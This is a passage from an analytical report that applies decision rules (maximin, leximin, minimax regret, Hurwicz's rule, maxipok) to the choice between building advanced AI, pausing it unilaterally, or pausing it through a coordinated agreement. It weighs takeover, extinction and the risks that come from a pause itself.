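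The basic result is about speeding up all technology together, while an AI pause would hold back one technology and let vaccines, disease monitoring and the engineering of pathogens continue. The result therefore doesn't prove that pausing AI is dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while everything else speeds up. In that case, moderate growth leaves humanity a chance of survival, but fast enough growth eliminates that chance. They also find that speed may make no difference to transition risk, because if creating a certain technology carries a fixed danger, creating it sooner only brings the danger forward.

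Their argument is strongest against a permanent, general standstill. It supports only one objection to pausing advanced AI for a few decades, which is the earlier example's point that waiting adds risk if the world is dangerous and AI would make it less so.

### Dangers that come from the pause itself

So far this report has assumed that AI development would stop and restart cleanly. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a real pause could go wrong. Some are political. For example, an early pause that seems pointless might make people unwilling to pause later, and an exemption for national security might move AI work into the military. Three of the fourteen could be severe enough to matter in a comparison of worst cases.

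The pause might never end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Whenever the restart date arrives, one more delay looks sensible. This could happen even if everyone acts consistently, because the decision-makers will usually be neither very old nor very ill, and so will have more to gain from waiting than many others. A leader that pauses alone has to decide again when a competitor catches up, but a worldwide ban leaves no competitor to force that decision. The benefits of advanced AI might then be lost for good, which some would count as an existential catastrophe.

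In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt, responds to several of these problems. To keep a pause from becoming permanent, it proposes restricting only the largest general-purpose models and stating in advance that development may resume once it is possible to build provably safe AI. Publishing a condition makes it harder to extend the pause out of habit. But nobody knows whether anyone can prove that a superintelligent system is safe, and if they can't, this condition would itself make the pause permanent. A lower standard of evidence would reduce that danger but increase the risk at launch.

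Enforcing a pause would take a lot of power. Bostrom worries that a strict worldwide regime could lead towards totalitarian government, and that accusations of cheating could start a conflict. PauseAI proposes a treaty that would track sales of specialised AI training chips, whose supply the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan largely control. Countries that broke the treaty would usually face economic sanctions, and in extreme cases military force.

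Watching a few chip suppliers is far less intrusive than watching everyone with a computer, but it may not be enough for long. PauseAI also wants to halt relevant improvements in algorithms, and concedes that these are harder to trace than hardware. If better methods let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips, inspectors would have to look in more places. Using military force to enforce a pause against a nuclear power could also cause the kind of war that people hope advanced AI would prevent.

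The end of a pause could also be dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody may train larger models, developers can make a sudden leap once the limit is lifted, and society would have had no practice with the systems in between. PauseAI quotes a calculation by Nora Belrose, who assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. The same sum would then buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

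PauseAI replies that the pause should also cover the relevant hardware research, and that nobody should resume until they know how to build safe AI. This is a good answer if governments choose when to end the pause, but a weaker one if the agreement collapses, because a country that leaves in a crisis will not wait for the safety condition and will start with whatever chips and methods have accumulated. The danger would then depend on how well the hardware limits had worked before the collapse.

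A long pause could also slow the safety research that is meant to end it, since that research goes faster when the real system is available to study. PauseAI proposes that regulators approve some training runs so that researchers can learn from larger systems. This would partly address the problem, but each exception would make the agreement harder to police and let capabilities advance.

PauseAI accepts that a bad compromise could be worse than no pause, such as a national pause that lets a worse actor win or an international one without proper enforcement. It proposes to prevent this by being clear and consistent about what it wants, but that offers little protection once governments start bargaining. PauseAI (2024) also urges individual countries, above all the United States, to begin at once, while arguing that a long pause has to be global.

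A more limited agreement would avoid some of these dangers. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period just before dangerous systems arrive, with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres are idle. Such an agreement would require less enforcement and give hardware less time to accumulate, but it would also leave less time to make AI safe.

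### What belongs in state D

A disaster belongs in state D only if it is an existential catastrophe that advanced AI would have prevented. The AI would have had to exist in time, work as intended, and be controlled by someone able and willing to use it to prevent the catastrophe.

Many disasters during a pause fail this test. A pandemic that kills millions but leaves the rest of humanity to recover isn't a 0 on the table's scale. A nuclear war that causes extinction fails the test if it would have come before anyone finished building the AI, or if the AI could not have stopped it, because Build then ends in extinction too. So does a disaster that a narrower AI could have prevented, such as one for designing vaccines, if the pause would have allowed that AI. Ordinary deaths from age and disease don't belong in D either, because the 90 for late success already accounts for them.

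If a war broke out over enforcement, or a reckless race followed the agreement's collapse, the pause would have helped cause the disaster, whereas in state D it only fails to prevent one. The war and the race therefore need states of their own, in which a Coordinated pause may also score 0.

In the earlier example, the full 4.9 per cent counted against the pause only because aligned AI would have ended the yearly risk. If AI would have prevented half of those extinctions, about 2.4 per cent should count against the pause. The 0 in D stays as long as any such extinction is realistically possible.

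## Maximin and leximin when every option has a catastrophic worst case

All three options in the table have a worst case of 0, so they tie under maximin and the rule permits any of them.

Maximin would still rank the two options equally if one had better odds of avoiding catastrophe. In a longer table with a hundred states, for example, they would tie even if a Coordinated pause ended in catastrophe in one state and Build did in ninety-nine.

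### Earlier forms of the problem

Critics of the precautionary principle ran into this difficulty in environmental debates. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe a 2002 analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson. Manson argued that every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, the evidence required that an activity might cause it, and a remedy. In the version he called the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic and the mere possibility that an activity might cause it is sufficient evidence.

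Manson compared this version with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because God might punish unbelievers for ever. The well-known reply is that there might be a different god, who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of caution. Similarly, a remedy for one catastrophe might cause another. Rendall's workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017) repeats Manson's example, in which cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, which brings militarist governments to power, and they fight a nuclear war.

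State D likewise gives a Coordinated pause a catastrophic worst case. It requires a less elaborate scenario, because the pause only has to fail to prevent a disaster.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more broadly in *Precautions & nature* that regulation always creates risks of its own, so a strong precautionary principle "condemns the very steps that it requires". It forbids regulating, doing nothing and everything in between. A rule against any option that might end in catastrophe would likewise forbid all three options in the table, even though the chooser has to take one of them.

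Maximin avoids that contradiction because it only compares options with each other. It permits every option in cases where the rule Sunstein criticizes forbids them all, so neither rule helps someone decide whether to pause.

Rendall answers the many-gods problem by bringing probabilities back. Pascal's wager fails because infinite rewards and punishments outweigh any difference in probability. The loss of humanity would be enormous but finite, so it still matters that high emissions are much more likely to ruin the future than emissions cuts are. This is a good answer, but a follower of maximin can't use it, because maximin ignores probabilities even when the losses are finite.

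Another answer is to count only realistic threats. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, attributes this restriction to the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends maximin for some environmental decisions. It would exclude vengeful gods and perhaps Manson's militarists. But in the AI table, the choice depends on how realistic a threat must be to count. If only state D is too unrealistic, Coordinated pause wins with a worst case of 90. If D counts but the evidence that alignment would fail is too speculative, A and B are excluded and Build wins with a worst case of 100.

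Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgement about its probability. Turner and Hartzell argue that if the principle requires too much evidence, it no longer applies in the uncertain cases for which people wanted it.

Gardiner also relies on the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for using maximin: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and by choosing differently would risk an outcome that is hard to accept. Gardiner illustrates them with two offers. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who cannot judge the odds has good reason to take the second offer.

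The example is persuasive because the cautious offer has a mild worst case. In the AI table, the guaranteed minimum is an existential catastrophe, and anyone would care about doing better than that. Rawls's conditions therefore give no reason to use maximin here, even to someone who accepts them.

### Must a follower of maximin party?

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom raised another objection to maximin. Nobody can completely rule out extinction, because a change in the vacuum of space that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment and destroy it. He concluded that anyone following maximin should do whatever brings the most benefit if extinction is coming, which means everyone should party as if there were no tomorrow. He considered this implausible.

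His argument needs a state in which humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, and the table has none. Each option scores 0 in some state, but that isn't enough, because every state also has an option that succeeds. Both pauses succeed in A, a Coordinated pause in B, Build and a Coordinated pause in C, and Build in D. The worst case depends on the choice, since it is A or B for a chooser who builds and D for one who joins a Coordinated pause.

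Suppose we add a state E, in which the vacuum changes and everyone dies next week. All three options score 0 in E, so they remain tied. To conclude from this tie that we should party, Bostrom has to compare how pleasant the last week would be. If all extinctions have the same value, that comparison is a way of breaking the tie, and maximin has no rule for breaking ties.

One could instead count the last week in each outcome's value, so that extinction after a good party is worth 0.001 and extinction after a dull week is worth 0. Maximin would then favour the party without a tie-break, provided that partying could not lead to anything worse. If partying instead of doing safety research could lead to a takeover worth less than 0, and the research would rule that out, maximin would favour the research.

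State E causes another problem for maximin. In Bradley's example of the bus and the walk, maximin favours walking because its worst case is −1, while the bus's is −2. If we add a state in which the vacuum kills the traveller on either route, with a value of −1,000, both worst cases become −1,000 and maximin no longer favours walking.

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, proposes that adding a state in which every option has the same outcome should not change the choice. Maximin violates this requirement. If an unavoidable catastrophe is always possible, and nothing worse is, then every option has the same worst case and maximin gives no guidance on any choice, which is a serious defect.

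### Giving takeover its own value

The tie depends on giving every catastrophe the same value. The table below gives takeover a value of $t$, assumed to be lower than the 90 for late success, and keeps 0 for extinction from other causes.

| Option | A | B | C | D | Worst case if $t<0$ | Worst case if $t>0$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build | $t$ | $t$ | 100 | 100 | $t$ | $t$ |
| Unilateral pause | 90 | $t$ | $t$ | 0 | $t$ | 0 |
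| Coordinated pause | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, if takeover is worse than extinction from other causes, a Coordinated pause is the best option, and Build and a Unilateral pause tie. If takeover is less bad, Build is best and the two pauses tie. Someone using maximin will therefore choose between Build and a Coordinated pause according to which catastrophe they think is worse.

Under maximin, only the sign of $t$ matters. The choice is a Coordinated pause whether $t$ is −0.01 or −1,000,000, but it changes to Build if $t$ is 0.01. Sunstein would first ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the chooser gives up to avoid it. When $t$ is close to 0, avoiding the slightly worse catastrophe gains almost nothing, so on his test it should not decide the choice.

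A Unilateral pause never beats Build in this table. To see what it would take, let $r$ be the value of takeover by a rival's AI and $t$ the value of takeover by the chooser's own. The worst case of Build is $t$, and that of a Unilateral pause is the lower of $r$ and 0. A Unilateral pause therefore beats Build only if

$$\min(r,0)>t.$$

This requires a takeover that the chooser causes to be worse than both extinction from other causes and a takeover that a rival causes. Someone might think the rival's takeover is less bad because they would not have caused it, but a person who cares only about what happens to the world has no such reason.

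These results also assume that each option can lead to only some of the catastrophes. In the table, Build never leads to extinction from other causes, and a Coordinated pause never leads to takeover. Neither assumption is very plausible. A race might provoke a war between the competing countries. Build would then also have an outcome worth 0, and all three options would tie again when $t$ is positive. The change in the vacuum that Bostrom describes would have the same effect.

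An agreement to pause might collapse into a reckless race, so Coordinated pause could also end in $t$. When $t$ is negative, all three options would then tie at $t$. As the chooser lists more ways things could go wrong, it becomes more likely that every option will have some route to the worse catastrophe, whichever that is.

### Leximin

Maximin's ties can be hard to defend even when no catastrophe is at stake. *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) gives an example in which a manager assigns five tasks to five workers and wants the least satisfied worker to be as satisfied as possible. One assignment gives the workers satisfaction levels of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The second makes two workers more satisfied and none less satisfied, yet maximin ranks the two assignments equally because the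 lowest level in both is 0.4. Researchers call this the "drowning effect".

Leximin gets rid of such ties. The chooser sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the worst ones. If they are equal, the chooser compares the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and stops at the first difference. With every catastrophe back at 0, the sorted outcomes are:

- Build: 0, 0, 100, 100
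- Unilateral pause: 0, 0, 0, 90
- Coordinated pause: 0, 90, 90, 90

All three options have a worst outcome of 0. A Coordinated pause ranks first because its second-worst outcome is 90, while the other two have 0. Build ranks above a Unilateral pause because its third-worst outcome is 100, while the Unilateral pause has 0.

Leximin ranks a Coordinated pause first because it ends in catastrophe in only one state, followed by Build with two and a Unilateral pause with three. This ranking looks sensible for a cautious rule, but it depends on counting states, which is sensible only if each state should count once.

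Suppose an analyst divides state D into D1, in which the disaster is a pandemic, and D2, in which it is a war. Each option has the same outcome in D1 and D2 as it had in D.

| Option | Sorted outcomes with one state D | Sorted outcomes with D1 and D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 |
| Unilateral pause | 0, 0, 0, 90 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 90 |
| Coordinated pause | 0, 90, 90, 90 | 0, 0, 90, 90, 90 |

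Build and a Coordinated pause now both begin with two 0s. The third value is 100 for Build and 90 for a Coordinated pause, so Build wins. The analyst has only described the same dangers from AI, pandemics and wars in more detail.

A supporter of the pause could split state A in the same way. Alignment might fail there because the system deceives its trainers or because the trainers give it the wrong goal. If these count as separate states, Build has three 0s against two for a Coordinated pause, and the pause is ahead again. In general, a Coordinated pause wins if the list contains more states in which alignment fails than states in which a pause ends in another disaster, and Build wins otherwise.

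Splitting states can also move a Unilateral pause ahead of Build. Dividing A in the original table into three states gives Build four 0s and a Unilateral pause only three. No split can move a Unilateral pause ahead of a Coordinated pause, which does at least as well in every state.

Splitting a state can change leximin's choice only when the options' worst cases tie, because otherwise leximin stops at the first comparison. Those ties are the cases in which people need leximin rather than maximin.

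### The axioms for choice under ignorance

In the early 1950s, several researchers began to judge rules of this kind by listing properties, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should satisfy and working out which rules satisfy them. Milnor did this in *Games Against Nature* (1951), where the "game" is a decision in which the opponent is the state of the world. He published a later version in 1954. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz was using such axioms in 1951 and credited them to Herman Chernoff. Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow returned to the subject in a 1972 paper.

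Four of the axioms explain what goes wrong with leximin, and what it would cost to repair it:

- **Ordering.** The chooser can rank all the options consistently, and the ranking of any two doesn't depend on which others are available.
- **Symmetry.** The names and order of the states make no difference.
- **Admissibility.** The chooser never picks an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.
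- **Deletion of repetitious states.** If two states have the same outcomes for every option, the chooser can merge them, or split them again, without changing the choice.

Maskin thinks the deletion axiom captures complete ignorance better than any of the other axioms. Someone who assigns probabilities can safely split a state by dividing its probability between the parts, but without probabilities there are no grounds for treating "a pandemic or a war" as two possibilities rather than one.

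Each axiom looks reasonable, but no rule can satisfy all four. Three invented options are enough to prove it.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Y | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 100 | 100 |

X and Y each give the same outcome in state 1 as in state 2, so the deletion axiom allows the chooser to merge those two states. X then has 0 and 100, while Y has 100 and 0. They differ only in the order of the states, so by symmetry they are equally good. In the original three states, Y and Z each have one 0 and two 100s, so by symmetry they are equally good too. If the ranking is consistent, X must then be as good as Z. But Z does at least as well as X in every state and better in state 2, so by admissibility Z must be better than X.

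Maximin, leximin and the protective criterion each escape the contradiction by giving up a different axiom. Barberà and Jackson (1988) compare the three rules in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*. To choose between two options under the protective criterion, one ignores the states in which they have the same outcome and compares their worst outcomes in the remaining states. Fortemps and Pirlot point out that a computer scientist working on logic independently proposed the same rule, and that researchers elsewhere call it DiscriMin.

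In the AI table, a Coordinated pause and a Unilateral pause differ only in B and C. The worst outcome in those states is 90 for the Coordinated pause and 0 for the Unilateral pause, so the Coordinated pause is better. Build and a Coordinated pause differ in all four states and both have a 0, so they tie. Build and a Unilateral pause share the 0 in B, but each also has a 0 in another state, so they tie too.

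| Rule | Axiom it gives up | Result with all catastrophes at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Admissibility | All three options tie |
| Leximin | Deletion of repetitious states | Coordinated pause first, but Build first if D is two states |
| Protective criterion | Ordering | Coordinated pause beats Unilateral pause, and Build ties with both |

The weakness of maximin is clearest in the comparison between the two pauses. A Coordinated pause is at least as good as a Unilateral pause in every state and much better in two of them, yet maximin ranks them equally. Someone who could choose either would have no reason to choose the Unilateral pause, so a rule that permits that choice is clearly flawed.

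The protective criterion reflects the difference, and splitting a state doesn't affect it. Its fault is that ties don't carry over from one pair of options to the next. It permits a chooser who starts with a Coordinated pause to swap it for Build, because the two tie, and then to swap Build for a Unilateral pause, because those tie too. The chooser ends up with a worse option than the one they started with. The criterion also doesn't rank Build against a Coordinated pause, so it doesn't settle the main question.

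Leximin ranks the options, but it violates Milnor's continuity axiom as well as the deletion axiom. Continuity requires an option that is best all the way to a limit to be among the best at the limit. If Build's catastrophes were worth slightly more than 0, leximin would favour Build, however small the difference. At exactly 0, it would favour a Coordinated pause instead. Maximin satisfies continuity because the options tie at 0, so Build is still among the best.

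As Maskin reports, Milnor showed that maximin is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, deletion, continuity, convexity and a weaker form of admissibility that applies only when one option is better in every state. Convexity means that if two options are both best, so is a compromise whose value in each state is halfway between theirs. This favours hedging, so people who aren't already cautious have less reason to accept convexity than those who are.

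Arrow and Hurwicz studied rules that need not satisfy convexity or continuity. The rules need only satisfy ordering, symmetry, deletion and a weak principle of dominance, under which an option that does at least as well as a best option in every state is also among the best. They proved that any such rule can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. The example of X, Y and Z shows why the number of states with a given outcome cannot matter, since X and Z come out equal although one has two 0s and the other only one.

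The worst outcome in the AI table is 0 for every option, and the best is 100 for Build and 90 for each pause. Rules of the Arrow and Hurwicz type must therefore rank Build at least as high as a Coordinated pause, at any level of pessimism. Build's only advantage under these rules is the ten-point deduction for delay. If late success were worth as much as prompt success, all three options would rank equally.

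If all catastrophes are equally bad and the chooser accepts these axioms, ignorance of the probabilities can produce a tie or favour racing, but it can't favour a Coordinated pause. To justify the pause, its supporters have to rank the catastrophes, make some claim about probabilities or reject one of the axioms. Rules based on regret, for example, violate the ordering axiom.

Sunstein considers the work on axioms inconclusive and thinks maximin remains a candidate for rational choice under uncertainty. That seems right as far as the proofs go. They show which properties cannot go together, and a person who cares more about the deletion axiom than about admissibility can keep maximin without contradiction, but must accept that it gives no guidance in this table.

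### Could a privileged list of states rescue leximin?

Leximin would be safe from splitting if there were one correct list of states. When leximin is used to compare policies by their effects on people, there is a correct list, because each entry can be one person's welfare and nobody can turn one person into two by describing them more finely. In a proof about leximin, Maskin treats each state as a member of a society and borrows a theorem about how a society should rank its options. The theorem also applies to states, but states have no natural unit like a person.

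One proposal is to use the shortest list of states that still separates different outcomes, by merging any states whose outcomes are the same for every option. A pandemic and a war then go back into D, the table has four states again, and leximin favours a Coordinated pause.

The trouble is that the shortest list depends on which options are available. Add a Unilateral pause combined with a crash vaccine programme, and suppose that the vaccines would stop the pandemic but not the war. This option scores 90 in A, 0 in B and C, 90 in the pandemic and 0 in the war. Because its outcomes differ between the pandemic and the war, the analyst can no longer merge them. The sorted outcomes are now:

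- Build: 0, 0, 100, 100, 100
- Coordinated pause: 0, 0, 90, 90, 90
- Unilateral pause with vaccines: 0, 0, 0, 90, 90

Adding the new option changes the choice from a Coordinated pause to Build, even though the new option loses to both of the others. Using the shortest list preserves the deletion axiom but gives up ordering, which the proof with X, Y and Z showed to be unavoidable.

Listing every possible state of the world in full detail would leave no states to split. But if there are infinitely many such states, and each option ends in catastrophe in infinitely many of them, every option's sorted outcomes begin with an endless run of 0s. Leximin would never reach a difference between the options, so they would tie, as they do under maximin. If the number of states is finite but vast, leximin would favour the option with the fewest catastrophic states, but nobody could count them, and we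 would still need a reason to give each one equal weight.

The most natural answer is that the states are equally likely. That would justify counting them, but it would also mean that the chooser knows the probabilities, and leximin was meant for choosers who don't. If the four states in the table were equally likely, the average value would be 67.5 for a Coordinated pause, 50 for Build and 22.5 for a Unilateral pause. The chooser could compare those averages, and would need a separate reason to keep looking at the worst outcomes first.

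## Minimax regret and other rules that still separate the options

Minimax regret compares options by how much better the chooser could have done, whereas maximin compares them only by how bad things could get. According to Dominitz and Manski, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested the idea in a 1951 review of a book by Wald. Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that someone following it might act as if completely ignorant, however much evidence they had. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that this happens in medical trials, where anyone following maximin ignores the results, whatever they are.

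Regret is the gap, in a given state, between an option's outcome and the best outcome any available option would have had. It is a difference between two values and not a feeling, so it applies even if nobody survives to feel it. In the symbols used for maximin, the rule solves

$$\min_{c \in C}\ \max_{s \in S}\ \Big[\max_{d \in C} w(d,s)-w(c,s)\Big].$$

The bracket gives the regret of option $c$ in state $s$, where $d$ stands for any option the chooser could have taken. The chooser finds each option's largest regret and then takes the option whose largest regret is smallest. Britain's National Grid has used this rule to help decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce (Anderson and Zachary, 2022, *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*).

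### Why building wins in the table

The best available outcome is 90 in A and B, where a Coordinated pause leads to late success, and 100 in C and D, where Build leads to prompt success. An option's regret in each case is the best available outcome minus the option's own outcome.

| Option | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Unilateral pause | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
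| Coordinated pause | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Minimax regret favors Build, because its largest regret is 90, compared with 100 for Coordinated pause. If alignment fails after building, the chooser has missed a late success worth 90. If another disaster happens during a coordinated pause, the chooser has missed a prompt success worth 100. Both catastrophes are worth 0, so the regrets differ only because a prompt success is worth more than a late one.

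The choice therefore depends on the ten points deducted for delay. Suppose instead that success after a Coordinated pause is worth 105, because a slower arrival gives people time to agree on how to govern the technology. The largest regrets are then 105 for Build, 105 for a Unilateral pause and 100 for a Coordinated pause, so the Coordinated pause wins. If success after a Coordinated pause is worth 100, all three options tie, as they do under maximin. *Econometrics For Decision Making* explains that minimax regret and maximin agree when the best achievable outcome is equally good in every state.

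It seems wrong for this to decide the choice. Prompt and late success are both far better than a catastrophe, and a chooser might reasonably care much more about avoiding catastrophe than about how soon success comes.

Minimax regret does better when catastrophes differ in value. If takeover is worth $t$ and extinction from other causes is worth 0, the largest regret is $90-t$ for Build and 100 for a Coordinated pause. The rule therefore selects the pause over Build when $t$ is below −10, so takeover has to be noticeably worse than extinction to outweigh the losses from delay. Under maximin, the choice flips as soon as $t$ passes 0. Minimax regret ranks Build above a Unilateral pause for every value of $t$.

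Under minimax regret, adding a state in which every option fails equally to the table also doesn't change the choice. In state E, everyone dies next week whatever the choice, so each option has a regret of 0. If a party would make that last week better by 0.001, not having the party has a regret of 0.001 in E, which is too small to affect the choice.

Anderson and Zachary give a reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin. A planner who looks only at worst outcomes may base every decision on one disaster scenario, even if the plans barely differ in it. Under minimax regret, a scenario matters only as far as the choice of plan affects its outcome.

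But the rule gives a very unlikely scenario the same weight as a likely one if the choice makes a difference in both. Without state D, the largest regret of a Coordinated pause would be 10, and it would easily beat Build. With D on the list, Build wins, even if D has only a one-in-a-million chance. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Unlike with leximin, though, splitting D into a pandemic and a war can't change the result, because the two parts would have the same regrets as D.

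### How an extra option changes the comparison

A company acting alone can choose only between Build and a Unilateral pause. Both fail in B, so neither has any regret there. Minimax regret favors Build, because its largest regret is 90, in A, while the largest for a Unilateral pause is 100, in C and D.

Suppose a Coordinated pause becomes available and its success is worth 105. It succeeds in B, so Build and a Unilateral pause each have a regret of 105 there. This is the largest regret for both, so they tie under minimax regret, even though their own outcomes haven't changed.

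A similar effect occurs with the original values. If only the two pauses are available, the largest regret is 0 for a Coordinated pause and 90 for a Unilateral pause. Adding Build raises both figures to 100, because Build achieves prompt success in D and neither pause does. The two pauses then rank equally, as they do under maximin, although the Coordinated pause is clearly better.

These cases violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the part of the ordering axiom that requires the ranking of two options not to depend on what else is available. Herman Chernoff called this a very serious objection in 1954 because removing an option nobody was going to choose could change the choice among the others.

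That can happen here too. If we add to the original table an invented scheme worth 110 in B, 0 in A and C, and −20 in D, Build's largest regret rises from 90 to 110, because the scheme does so much better in B. The largest regret of a Coordinated pause stays at 100, and the scheme's is 120. Adding the scheme therefore changes the choice from Build to a Coordinated pause, even though the chooser rejects the scheme itself.

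Anderson and Zachary show that any option that is the single best in some state can be made to win under minimax regret by adding a suitably designed extra option. They worry that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this. In a debate about AI, anyone who helps draw up the list of options could do the same by adding an extravagant proposal that works in one state and fails in the rest.

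Choices between pairs of options can also go round in a circle, as they do with these invented values.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Y | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Z | 10 | 10 | 40 |

If only X and Y are available, X's largest regret is 10 and Y's is 20, so X wins. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. When all three are available, each has a largest regret of 20, so they tie.

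### How defenders of regret reply

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that breaking an axiom of this kind isn't enough to condemn a rule, because the context of the decision matters too. Manski asks what harm the violation does, and explains in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that an option that is the only winner under minimax regret is never dominated, meaning that no other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If several options tie for first, at least one of them is generally undominated.

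Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) prove a related result in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* for choosers who consider a range of probabilities. If such a chooser picks the single option whose largest regret is smallest, no other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the range.

This shows that a follower of minimax regret need not pass up an option that is certain to do better. But it doesn't help much with the invented scheme, because Build and a Coordinated pause are both undominated and Manski's test allows either. It would still be strange if humanity's choice between them depended on whether someone had added a bad option to the list. Manski does not claim that the rule finds the right answer. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he says that when no option dominates, one can call a choice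 "reasonable" but not optimal.

The economist Jörg Stoye replaces the independence axiom with weaker ones. Anderson and Zachary report that his eight axioms together imply minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every state, some old option is at least as good as it. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive.

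Under the weaker axiom, adding certain options to the AI table doesn't change minimax regret's choice. Adding a Unilateral pause with a crash vaccine programme could reverse leximin's choice, but it makes no difference under minimax regret because an existing option does at least as well in every state. The axiom doesn't cover adding a Coordinated pause worth 105, which beats every other option in states A, B and C and so increases their regret there.

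This defence has some merit. If an agreement becomes possible, racing and stopping alone both look worse than before, because the chooser could now do much better. But it is hard to see why they should become equally bad. Stoye's axiom also doesn't prevent a fanciful option that is best in one state from changing the ranking, so anyone using the rule has to check that every option on the list is real.

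Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any continuous regret-based rule that satisfies the independence axiom amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A chooser who uses such a rule therefore has to accept either that the result depends on which options are listed or that the rule is equivalent to assigning probabilities.

### The probabilities behind the rule

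Manski sees an advantage in minimax regret when a planner can divide a decision. If nobody knows which of two treatments is better, the rule recommends giving each to part of the population, which limits the damage from choosing the wrong one. Pausing AI in half the world would not confine extinction to the other half, but a chooser could decide at random between building and pausing.

Suppose a chooser picks Build with probability $q$ and a Coordinated pause otherwise, and judges each state by the average outcome. The regret is $90q$ in A and B and $100(1-q)$ in D. The maximum regret is lowest when $q$ is about 53 per cent, where it is about 47, compared with 90 for Build alone. Under maximin the three options tie, but the best choice would again be a random one, with a 47 per cent probability of Build.

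Few people would want to settle the future of humanity by a random draw, and the chooser might not stick to the result. If the draw selects Coordinated pause, the largest regret is again 100 for that option and 90 for Build, so anyone who reapplies minimax regret will want to build.

In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) find a similar problem when people learn from data. A researcher might use minimax regret to plan what to do after each possible result, then prefer a different action once the result comes in. A government could likewise agree in advance to end a pause if certain safety tests succeed, then change its mind when it sees the results.

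Lim and Park test whether such a plan is credible by looking for a set of probabilities under which an ordinary expected-value calculation would support it, then asking whether it is reasonable to act as if those probabilities were true. For the random choice between Build and a Coordinated pause, the probabilities are about 53 per cent for alignment failing (A or B) and 47 per cent for D.

A figure of 47 per cent is very high for D. The chance of extinction during a 50-year pause was only 4.9 per cent in the earlier example, which used an invented yearly risk. A chooser who finds 47 per cent absurd knows enough about the probabilities to distrust the rule.

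### Weighing the best case against the worst

Hurwicz's rule gives some weight to hope. The chooser picks a number $h$ between 0 and 1 to express how pessimistic they are, and scores each option as

$$h\times\text{worst outcome}+(1-h)\times\text{best outcome}.$$

If $h$ is 1, the rule is the same as maximin. If $h$ is 0, the chooser looks only at the best case.

In the table, Build scores $100(1-h)$ and each pause scores $90(1-h)$, so Build wins unless the chooser is completely pessimistic ($h=1$). If the best outcome of a Coordinated pause were worth 105 rather than 90, the Coordinated pause would win instead.

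Pessimism matters once takeover has its own value. A Coordinated pause beats Build when

$$t<-10\,\frac{1-h}{h}.$$

With equal weight on the best and worst cases, takeover has to be worth less than −10. If the worst case gets 90 per cent of the weight, a value below about −1.1 is enough.

Like the other rules that Arrow and Hurwicz studied, this one ignores how many states an option succeeds in.

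### Minimising the probability of catastrophe

Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people who want to help humanity as a whole. In the table, the probability of catastrophe is $P(A)+P(B)$ for Build, $P(B)+P(C)+P(D)$ for a Unilateral pause, and $P(D)$ for a Coordinated pause.

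A Coordinated pause is therefore better than Build when

$$P(D)<P(A)+P(B).$$

The chooser doesn't need exact probabilities to apply this. They only have to judge whether a disaster that AI would have averted is less likely during a pause than misaligned AI is in a race. Someone who puts the risk of misaligned AI at 15 per cent would favour the pause as long as they put the risk of such a disaster below that. The comparison assumes, as the table does, that the agreement holds and that alignment succeeds by the end of the pause.

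A Unilateral pause is better than Build when

$$P(C)+P(D)<P(A).$$

State B drops out because both options fail there. The condition requires state A, in which alignment would fail and rivals would hold back, to be more likely than C and D combined. There is little evidence that rivals would follow a long pause, so a $P(A)$ above that sum is hard to justify unless the chooser thinks C and D are both very unlikely.

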